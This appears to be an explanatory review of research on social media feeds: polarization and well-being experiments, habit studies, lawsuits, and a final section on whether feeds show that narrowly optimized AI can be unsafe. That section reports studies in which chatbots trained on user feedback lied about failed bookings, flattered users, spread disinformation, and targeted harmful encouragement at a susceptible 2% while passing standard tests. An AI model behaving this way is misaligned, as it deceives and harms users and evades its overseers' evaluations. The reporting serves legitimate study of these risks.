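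People shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those shown more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but finding opposite effects in two separate experiments is more convincing than either result alone. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference did not appear in the survey after the experiment, which asked about the previous week. The researchers surveyed people the day after the study ended, so it is unknown how long the change in warmth lasted.

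This experiment may have affected hostility, when Gauthier and colleagues' did not, because it changed the feed more. Pushing hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%, whereas switching X's whole algorithm on or off changed the share of political posts by about four percentage points. Hostile posts can affect people's feelings even if the ordinary ranking doesn't add enough of them, compared with a chronological feed, to produce a measurable difference.

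In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested gentler changes on more people and for longer. They ran five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Some moved constructive posts up the feed, and others replaced political posts with ones that both parties might value or added items from reliable news sources. The sample was 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729.

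Averaged over the five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (significant at the 5% level). The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other fell by 1.5 degrees. The ranking that added news and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage each had a significant effect separately. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change detectably.

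The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The effect on polarization is therefore weaker evidence by itself than it would be if polarization had been the only main outcome. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them everywhere.

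Six months of treatment in one study did not produce a larger effect than one week in the other. The comparison is rough because the studies changed different posts by different amounts, but it gives no sign that small weekly effects keep adding up. Stray and colleagues think users had largely adjusted by the end of the six months, since people usually take about three months to adapt to a new ranking.

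Shorter experiments on simulated platforms are even harder to interpret. In 2025, Liu and colleagues published experiments in *PNAS* that briefly exposed people to filter-bubble recommendations on YouTube. The paper's title reports "limited polarization effects". Stray and colleagues group these experiments with other laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results they consider inconclusive and perhaps not applicable to ordinary use.

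In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 1,000 people gave their views on six topics, saw feeds of just three posts, and gave their views again. The experiment found that other rankings could lead to more accurate and less polarized beliefs than ranking by engagement. This suggests that people revise their stated views within minutes, but it doesn't establish that the revisions last a month. An experiment this short can also miss changes in deep attitudes, which happen slowly. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than party identity, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change.

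### What a test on individuals misses

Suppose that people's hostility depends on their own feed and also on what their friends, politicians and journalists say, which in turn depends on everybody's feeds. A simple version is

$$y_i = a + b f_i + c\bar f$$

where *y* is person *i*'s hostility, *f* is 1 if that person has a new feed and 0 otherwise, and *f̄* is the share of the population that has it. An experiment compares people with *f* = 1 and people with *f* = 0 in the same society. The term *c f̄* is the same for both groups and cancels out, so the experiment measures only *b*. If the platform gave the new feed to everyone, hostility would change by *b* + *c*.

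If *b* is −1.5 degrees and *c* is −3, the experiment measures a reduction of 1.5 degrees, but a full launch would produce a reduction of 4.5. If *c* is +1.5 instead, a full launch would have no effect. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of *b* more precise. A null result doesn't rule out an effect from a full launch either, since *b* can be zero when *c* is not.

In Kalra's experiment, only 1% of users got random posts, so the app's creators had no reason to change what they made. Kalra treats this as an advantage, because it isolates how individuals respond. But it also means the experiment leaves out creators adapting to the ranking, as European political parties told Facebook they had done with their messages. Stray and colleagues could not test what would happen if everyone got their rankings, but they expect polarization would fall further, because creators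 would adapt and less polarized people share less polarizing material.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favored the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how common it was to post such things, and this was linked to stronger intentions to post more of them. If people act on those intentions, the effect could spread, because their posts would change what others see.

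The Bluesky experiment found part of this process on a real network, where engagement ranking made people worse at judging what others on the site normally post. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* reports that only 6% of the posts on Bluesky were toxic, and that this kind of ranking promotes a small number of accounts that are good at provoking a response. However, people did not interact more with such posts, which is a reason to doubt that the whole loop operates, at least over the length of that experiment.

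To estimate *c*, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities and compare those communities with others. For instance, they could introduce a new ranking in some randomly chosen countries a year before the rest. Such a test would compare far fewer units than one with thousands of individuals, and national elections or scandals could easily hide a small effect. A platform would also have to cooperate.

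Slow effects are also hard to detect. Most of these experiments would miss a feed's effect on opinions if it were only 0.02 standard deviations a year, though it would add up to 0.2 over ten years if it continued at the same rate. The results so far neither establish such a drift nor rule it out.

### Did people come to want different things?

The change in policy priorities on X is the closest these political experiments come to showing a shift in preferences. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people gave more weight to issues such as immigration, crime and inflation. But even this might be a change in belief, since someone who reads more posts about crime may conclude that crime is rising and so rank it higher.

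The thermometer results are about feelings toward other people, which are closer to preferences than beliefs about the news are. They support the third step of Russell's argument, that what people see can change them, though the changes were small and came from rankings that researchers designed to affect hostility. In a feed that maximizes engagement, the optimization would have to produce such changes without that design, and the changes would have to increase engagement.

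None of these studies isolates that gain. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to X's algorithmic feed, but the posts in that feed also averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because of the posts, whether or not their opinions had changed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both groups the same feed after the seven weeks. If the people who had been on the algorithmic feed then engaged more with identical posts, the earlier exposure would have made them more valuable to the platform, though perhaps only by getting them into the habit of opening the app.

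## What feeds do to time, habits and well-being

A person can open an app out of habit and enjoy it, or open it every night and wish they hadn't. The platform's logs look the same in both cases, so measuring unwanted use requires evidence of what people would have chosen beforehand.

### Habit, self-control and addiction

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) takes its definitions from economic research on cigarettes and alcohol. A product is habit-forming if using it more today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. People have a self-control problem if they use it more than they would have chosen in advance. The paper defines addiction as the combination of the two.

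Simply liking something involves neither habit formation nor a self-control problem. Someone who plans to watch cooking videos for an hour, does so, and would make the same plan again is enjoying a hobby. Habit formation alone can be harmless, since people may use an app more because they have learned how it works or made friends there. Habit formation does more damage when someone already has a self-control problem, because each evening of overuse makes the next one more likely.

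Doctors use a different standard from economists. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), notes that the main American manual of mental disorders recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioral addiction but does not list social media addiction. Many people can therefore be addicted by the economists' definition without having a diagnosable disorder.

### Payments, limits and predictions

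In the spring of 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and put software on their phones that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still spent 19 minutes a day less than the others for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, their use should have returned to its old level immediately.

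To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before they faced the temptation. Nobody paid them to use the tool, yet 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use. Their time on the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, whereas people who always did as they had planned would have no reason to pay for it.

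The third measure compares predicted with actual use. Participants who had neither the payment nor the tool predicted their screen time for the coming weeks, with a small reward for accuracy and a reminder of their recent use. They underestimated it by about 6 minutes a day. This is small compared with the 22 minutes that the limits removed, so people seem to be aware of most of their self-control problem.

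Participants were also aware of their habits but did little about them. They correctly predicted that the payments would reduce their use even after the money stopped. But those who knew three weeks ahead that payments were coming barely cut down beforehand, although doing so would have made the money easier to earn. Their reduction was about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account.

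### From 22 minutes to 48

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is about twice the effect of the limits because it also includes the effect of the habit that overuse builds.

The model divides time into three-week periods. A person enters each period with a stock of habit, *s*, left over from earlier use, *x*:

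$$s_{t+1}=\rho(s_t+x_t)$$

Here ρ is the share of the stock that survives into the next period. In slightly simplified notation, use in each period is

$$x_t=b+\lambda s_t+g$$

where *b* is what the person would choose without habit or temptation, λ is the strength of habit, and *g* is the extra time that temptation adds.

The effects of the payments give estimates of ρ and λ. A 56-minute cut led to a 19-minute cut in the next period, so λρ is 19/56, or about 0.34. The 12-minute cut in the period after that shows how fast the habit fades, and gives a ρ of about 0.3 and a λ of about 1.15.

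The limits reveal *g*. In the first three weeks they reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the researchers assume that they removed all temptation. If use is steady from one period to the next, habit adds λρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.49 minutes, for every minute of daily use. Removing temptation therefore saves 24 minutes directly, another 12 as the habit weakens, another 6 after that, and so on:

$$\frac{24.3}{1-0.49}\approx 48$$

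The 48-minute figure is an extrapolation, and one result in the experiment counts against it. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. The measured 22 minutes are firmer evidence. However, many participants could override a limit after a short wait, so the limits probably left some temptation in place, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions give estimates above 48 minutes.

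The same results can be used to estimate the cost of temptation in dollars. Since a payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, a reduction of 24.3 minutes corresponds to about $1.09 an hour. The overused time therefore costs people between nothing and $1.09 an hour more than it is worth to them, or about 55 cents on average. That is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits.

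The 2026 brief puts the loss for all American users at about $20 billion a year. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse something that still benefits them overall.

The effect varies widely around the average. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, studied in the first months of the pandemic and before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the results are weak evidence about children. The estimate is a rough measure of the impulsive self's effect in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it covers six apps together, one of which is a web browser with no feed of its own.

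### Paying people to leave

Using an app less may or may not make people feel better. In the 2020 experiment, people who received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and the study found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. An earlier experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks found an improvement of the same size.

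*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, and the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

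At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested.

Leaving Facebook or Instagram had small effects on well-being. The improvement from leaving Facebook, 0.060 standard deviations, would move a person from above 50% of people to above 52.4%. The average psychological treatment in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook did about 22% as much and leaving Instagram about 15%.

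Some groups may benefit more than others. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the score by 0.111, while the effect in every other group was less than half as large and not clearly different from zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook had larger effects among people over 35.

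Participants who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone time fell by only about 9 minutes a day. Leaving Instagram did not measurably reduce total phone time. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with other apps, many of which have their own feeds, so it can't show what would happen to people who gave up feeds altogether.

Researchers disagree about what such results imply for teenagers. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue from seven lines of evidence, including surveys, company documents and experiments, that the harm is severe and widespread enough to change the mental health of whole populations. Critics answer that trials of heavy users quitting have found only small effects. The trials in this section do not resolve this disagreement, because they studied adults for a few weeks and removed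 individuals from platforms their friends were still using.

### If everyone left at once

Someone who quits a social media app alone can miss jokes, invitations and news that everyone else has seen. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. The students chose repeatedly between keeping the app and receiving various sums of money, knowing that the researchers might carry out one of their choices.

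These are the average answers from people who used the app:

| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, after the researchers have asked other students to deactivate | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual way to value a product compares using it with not using it while everybody else carries on. If *u*(1, *X*) is a person's well-being as a user when a share *X* of other people use the product, and *u*(0, *X*) is that person's well-being as a non-user, the usual measure is

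$$u(1,X)-u(0,X)$$

By this measure TikTok is worth $55 to its average user in the study. The other comparison is with a world in which nobody has the product:

$$u(1,X)-u(0,0)$$

By this measure, TikTok is worth −$24. The $79 gap between the two measures is the cost of being left out while others keep using the app. For Instagram, the gap is $53.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each person is better off joining because others have joined, but many would be better off if nobody had. The evidence is stronger for TikTok, where 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave, than for Instagram, where 46% would and the median user would want to be paid $10 if everyone left.

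To check whether students might just dislike technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones, the researchers repeated the study with navigation apps. People can use these apps without making anyone else feel left out, and the average user placed a clearly positive value on their existence. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *Product market traps in social media* (2026), fear of missing out is the main reason users give for staying on a platform they wish would disappear. Among users with that wish, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave this reason.

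The general deactivation never happened on any campus, because the researchers had promised it only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. Participants in the Instagram survey gave it a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, so the results leave out many people. Students may also depend on a shared social life more than other adults do.

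The result weakens the case for treating return visits as a sign of value, since a person may return deliberately and still wish the app did not exist. An A/B test can't detect this, because everyone else has the app whichever group a user is in. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a company can gain users by making life worse for people who stay away, without improving the product.

### How much of this comes from the ranking?

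Experiments in which people deactivate their accounts or limit their time cannot show how much of the effect comes from the software that orders the feed. Deactivation removes the ranked posts, notifications, endless scrolling and contact with friends all at once, and a time limit restricts them all.

The tests of chronological feeds come closer to isolating the effect of ranking, because they changed the order of posts and left friends, notifications and scrolling in place. The 20% fall in time on Facebook in the 2020 test is a reasonable estimate of how much use ranking adds, but it doesn't show how much of that added time people regretted or would have chosen in advance.

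A researcher could find out by combining the two methods. Half the participants would get a ranked feed and half a chronological one, and everyone would get the same tool for setting limits. If people with the ranked feed used the tool to remove 25 minutes a day and people with the chronological feed removed 15, ranking would account for about 10 minutes of unwanted use a day. Participants could also choose each evening which feed they would get the next day. In a 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a feature counts as addictive rather than merely engaging if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it. They say more research on this distinction would help lawmakers and courts.

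The same design would work for notifications or endless scrolling, which a company can easily switch off for a random group of users. None of the experiments described here did so.

Even with perfect data, researchers could not assign ranking a single share of the time people spend on a feed, because its effect depends on the feed's other features. In an invented example, people spend 60 minutes a day on an endless ranked feed, 45 on a ranked feed that stops after fifty posts, 45 on an endless chronological feed, and 40 on a chronological feed that stops after fifty posts. Ranking then adds 15 minutes to the endless feed but only 5 to the one that stops.

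The effect of having friends on a platform is the hardest to isolate, because when an experiment takes individuals off the platform, their friends stay on it. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, used a proposed US ban on TikTok, under which all users would leave at once. People valued other social apps substantially more under such a ban than when they imagined leaving by themselves, presumably because their friends would be moving too. What people do after quitting by themselves is therefore a poor guide to what they would do if a platform closed.

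### Verdicts and settlements

Courts have had to judge these products without such experiments. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first social media addiction lawsuit to reach trial, out of thousands pending. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman identified in court records as K.G.M. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jury found that Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It also found that Meta knew or should have known that the design or operation was likely to be dangerous to minors. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) records the same findings for YouTube.

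The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury added $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Good Morning America reports that two of the twelve jurors sided with the companies on every question. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a child safety case.

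The Los Angeles verdict concerns what happened to one person and doesn't estimate how many users a feed harms or by how much. An average effect of 0.04 standard deviations among adults is compatible with serious harm to a particular teenager. The negligence questions also cover each platform's design as a whole, so the answers don't separate the ranking from autoplay or notifications.

A larger trial of Meta opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. The states suing Meta accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the dangers from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in defense of Meta's record on child safety and privacy. The trial ended within days, before the jury reached a verdict. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement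 with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about 8% of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, report a maximum of $16.8 billion.

Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the states' evidence was good enough. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial is costly and embarrassing even if it might win.

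The proposed terms show more about which features the states considered harmful. Children using Facebook and Instagram would have a hard cap on daily time and pauses during use. Meta would stop sending them push notifications during school hours on weekdays, limit features that invite comparison, such as "like" counts, and add controls on harmful content. The hard cap resembles the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, except that users don't choose it. These measures restrict how a feed can affect a child's day, but they don't replace engagement as the objective used to rank posts.

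New York's SAFE for Kids Act targets ranking itself by prohibiting platforms from showing algorithmically selected feeds to people under 18 without a parent's consent. If the state enforces the law while leaving notifications and scrolling alone, it could produce some of the missing evidence about how ranking affects a whole population of teenagers.

The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

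## Do feeds show that a narrow task does not make strong optimization safe?

Courts and regulators ask whether a particular product harmed its users. Some writers on AI safety ask what feeds show about optimized systems in general. If a program that only puts posts in order can do serious damage when a company optimizes it hard enough, then giving an AI system a small job is a poor way to make it safe. The argument has five premises:

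1. Feeds are narrow.
2. Companies optimize them strongly.
3. Feeds have large unwanted effects.
4. The optimization causes those effects.
5. The same would hold for other narrow systems.

One harmful feed is enough to refute the claim that every narrow system is safe, but a warning about systems nobody has built yet depends on all five premises.

### Two essays from 2019

Vendrov and Nixon treat feeds mainly as practice for making a general AI serve its users well. They guess that doing this for recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the larger problem, though they can imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%. They also warn that better feeds might lead people to trust AI too much, even though the remedies that worked on feeds might fail on more capable systems.

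In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a broader argument. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants a person's vote can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But it can't learn by trial and error how to help that person figure out which candidate would bring about the society they want, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded. Christiano expects that people will notice and correct faulty measures for a while. Eventually, he argues, the systems will become too complex for that, and correcting them will also become trial and error aimed at something measurable.

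Readers of Christiano's essay brought up feeds, though the essay itself does not use them as an example. Carl Shulman expected people with reasonably well-behaved AI to use it to undo things like Facebook's "click-maximization manipulation". Another reader, Zvi, asked whether the essay described the future or the present. Tobias Baumann objected that human organizations also chase what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, or choosing whatever a model predicts will work.

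That fairly describes A/B testing and ranking by predicted engagement. But the danger in Christiano's argument comes from the measured goal, so the argument would apply equally to a system with a broad task. Russell's claim that feeds benefit from making people more predictable is closer to the five-premise argument, since it concerns software that only selects content.

### Narrow software and a broad company

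The ranking software is narrow, since it can only choose and order posts, but the company that runs it is not. A critic could therefore say that feeds only show how much harm a large organization can do with a limited tool.

I think this objection is correct about feeds, but it doesn't show that a narrow task is a safeguard, because every narrow AI system has some organization behind it.

The organization's targets and tests determine what the software learns to do, so anyone who relies on a narrow task for safety has to count them as part of the system.

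The evidence is mixed on whether feeds are strongly optimized. Platforms choose from huge numbers of posts and test constantly, but the low engagement rates Narayanan reports suggest that they predict individuals' behavior poorly. If so, feeds are weak evidence about strong optimization, even if they do a lot of harm. A better optimizer would not necessarily do more harm. Optimizing over a longer period gave YouTube a reason to avoid clickbait, but it made manipulation worse in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

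In the comments under their essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, can carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought most systems trained this way were better described as repeating what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing programs. Later publications by companies mostly support Shah, because the systems they describe rarely look more than a few hours ahead.

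### How large are the unwanted effects?

Shah mainly objected that Vendrov and Nixon had hardly any evidence of harm. They supported their list of harms with four links. Two led to news articles, which Shah disregarded on principle. One led to a study of users' beliefs about Facebook's algorithm, and the last to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, whose result might have as much to do with email as with feeds. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders cause a major problem. Vendrov and Nixon agreed that they should have labeled the claims as uncertain, and added the 2021 correction. They said their case for working on feeds did not depend on those claims.

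The five-premise argument does depend on them. Later experiments provide better evidence, and most of the average effects they found on well-being and political opinions are small. The estimated effect of self-control problems on how much time people spend is larger, but that estimate covers the apps as a whole.

Small effects can still add up. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, though, and multiplying it by billions of hours magnifies any error. Shah pointed out that even the direction of a change can be hard to predict. For example, if people could tell a feed in plain language what they wanted, they might ask for proof that their political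 opponents are terrible.

A Netflix engineer who commented on the essay didn't know how anyone would measure whether a recommender serves its users. People surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, the engineer wrote, and the company earns money from subscriptions, so it should want what its customers are willing to pay for. Another commenter was watching more YouTube than they wanted because of its recommendations, and had been trying to turn them off. Many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to lose it, which is another reason not to treat continued use as proof of benefit.

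### Does pushing harder make it worse?

All these effects could have causes other than optimization, since people also respond to their friends, notifications and whatever others post. The experiments on X and Facebook show that ranking causes some of the effects. But they replaced one ranking with a very different one, so they can't show whether harm grows as a company optimizes the same metric more strongly. A direct test would change only the weight on that metric.

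Meta ran such a test on a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of learning from users' reactions partly from recommender systems. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict the hearts, then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot. They made three versions that all gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 but gave hearts different weights, and they tried each version on at least a million messages from real users.

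| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the largest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had given no sign of leaving. Meta had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week, but training on hearts pushed the chatbot toward ending conversations.

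This is good evidence that more pressure on one signal can increase an unwanted effect. But the effect was mild, and the helpfulness scores came from another model. The test did not measure whether anyone was worse off.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a mathematical account of the same process. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't, and RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents optimization pressure by a number β. In the standard form of this training, the chance of a reply *y* to a message *x* becomes

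$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the model before this training and *r* is the reward. Suppose the original model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that agreement earns one more point of reward than correction. With β at 1, the model agrees 40% of the time, and with β at 3, 83%. If correction earned the extra point instead, a β of 3 would reduce agreement to about 1%. Pressure strengthens whatever the reward favors, so it can remove a fault as well as create one.

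### Chess, translation and reactions

The obvious objection to extending the argument from feeds to other narrow systems is that chess engines and machine translators are also narrow and strongly optimized, but have not drawn similar complaints.

| System | What raises its score | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Winning the game | Make legal moves |
| Translator | Accurate translation | Turn one text into another |
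| Feed | Users' reactions | Choose and order existing items |
| Chatbot trained on reactions | Users' reactions | Write almost anything, and sometimes use other software |

A chess engine gains nothing by changing what people want, and neither does a translation system judged by accuracy. Translation services also have very large audiences, so the number of users alone can't explain the trouble with feeds. A more likely explanation is that a feed's score depends on how people react.

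El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, provide some evidence for this from other fairly narrow jobs. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The 188.6% rise may reflect a low starting point, and real audiences might punish lies more quickly. Still, the results suggest that the premise about other narrow systems is plausible for systems rewarded for winning people's approval, though chess and translation show that it does not hold in general.

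### The susceptible two percent

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings gets much the same kind of signal as a feed, but it can write its own material. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such a system might learn. They started with a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

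In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking software failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if they were told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of traveling. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to encourage drug use or violence when people in therapy-like conversations wanted its approval.

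The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training can favor this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they give a thumbs-up to good advice 30% of the time and to harmful encouragement 90% of the time. For other users, the rates are 80% and 10%. Giving everyone good advice then gets a thumbs-up 79.0% of the time on average, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets one 11.6% of the time. A chatbot that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the other 98% good advice gets a thumbs-up 80.2% of the time, which is 1.2 percentage points more than good advice for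 everyone.

Two remedies helped only in part. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed no difference at all for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

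Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and their simulated users were not always realistic. The experiments show what a chatbot can learn to do if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. The chatbot learned harmful behavior without a long horizon, since each conversation lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much further.

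### A flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had made several changes, including adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

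Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

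This case involved real users and a commercial product, but OpenAI made several changes at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that a harmful change can pass an A/B test. The fault was unusually easy to see because anyone could read a flattering reply and post it online. A feed that puts posts in a slightly different order leaves no such evidence, and neither would a chatbot that misbehaved with 2% of its users.

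### What chatbot studies found in 2026

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used software to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that didn't reflect their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 such conversations daily.

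In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This is consistent with training on ratings encouraging such replies, but people who want agreement may also rate more generously. Sharma and colleagues found a few dozen cases of people apparently acting on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed. Most of these people still held the beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. Other users regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them.

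Warning users may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. The user soon notices heavy flattery and becomes skeptical, but milder flattery can still make the user increasingly confident of something false. These results come from simulations, and real people may be more gullible or may lose interest.

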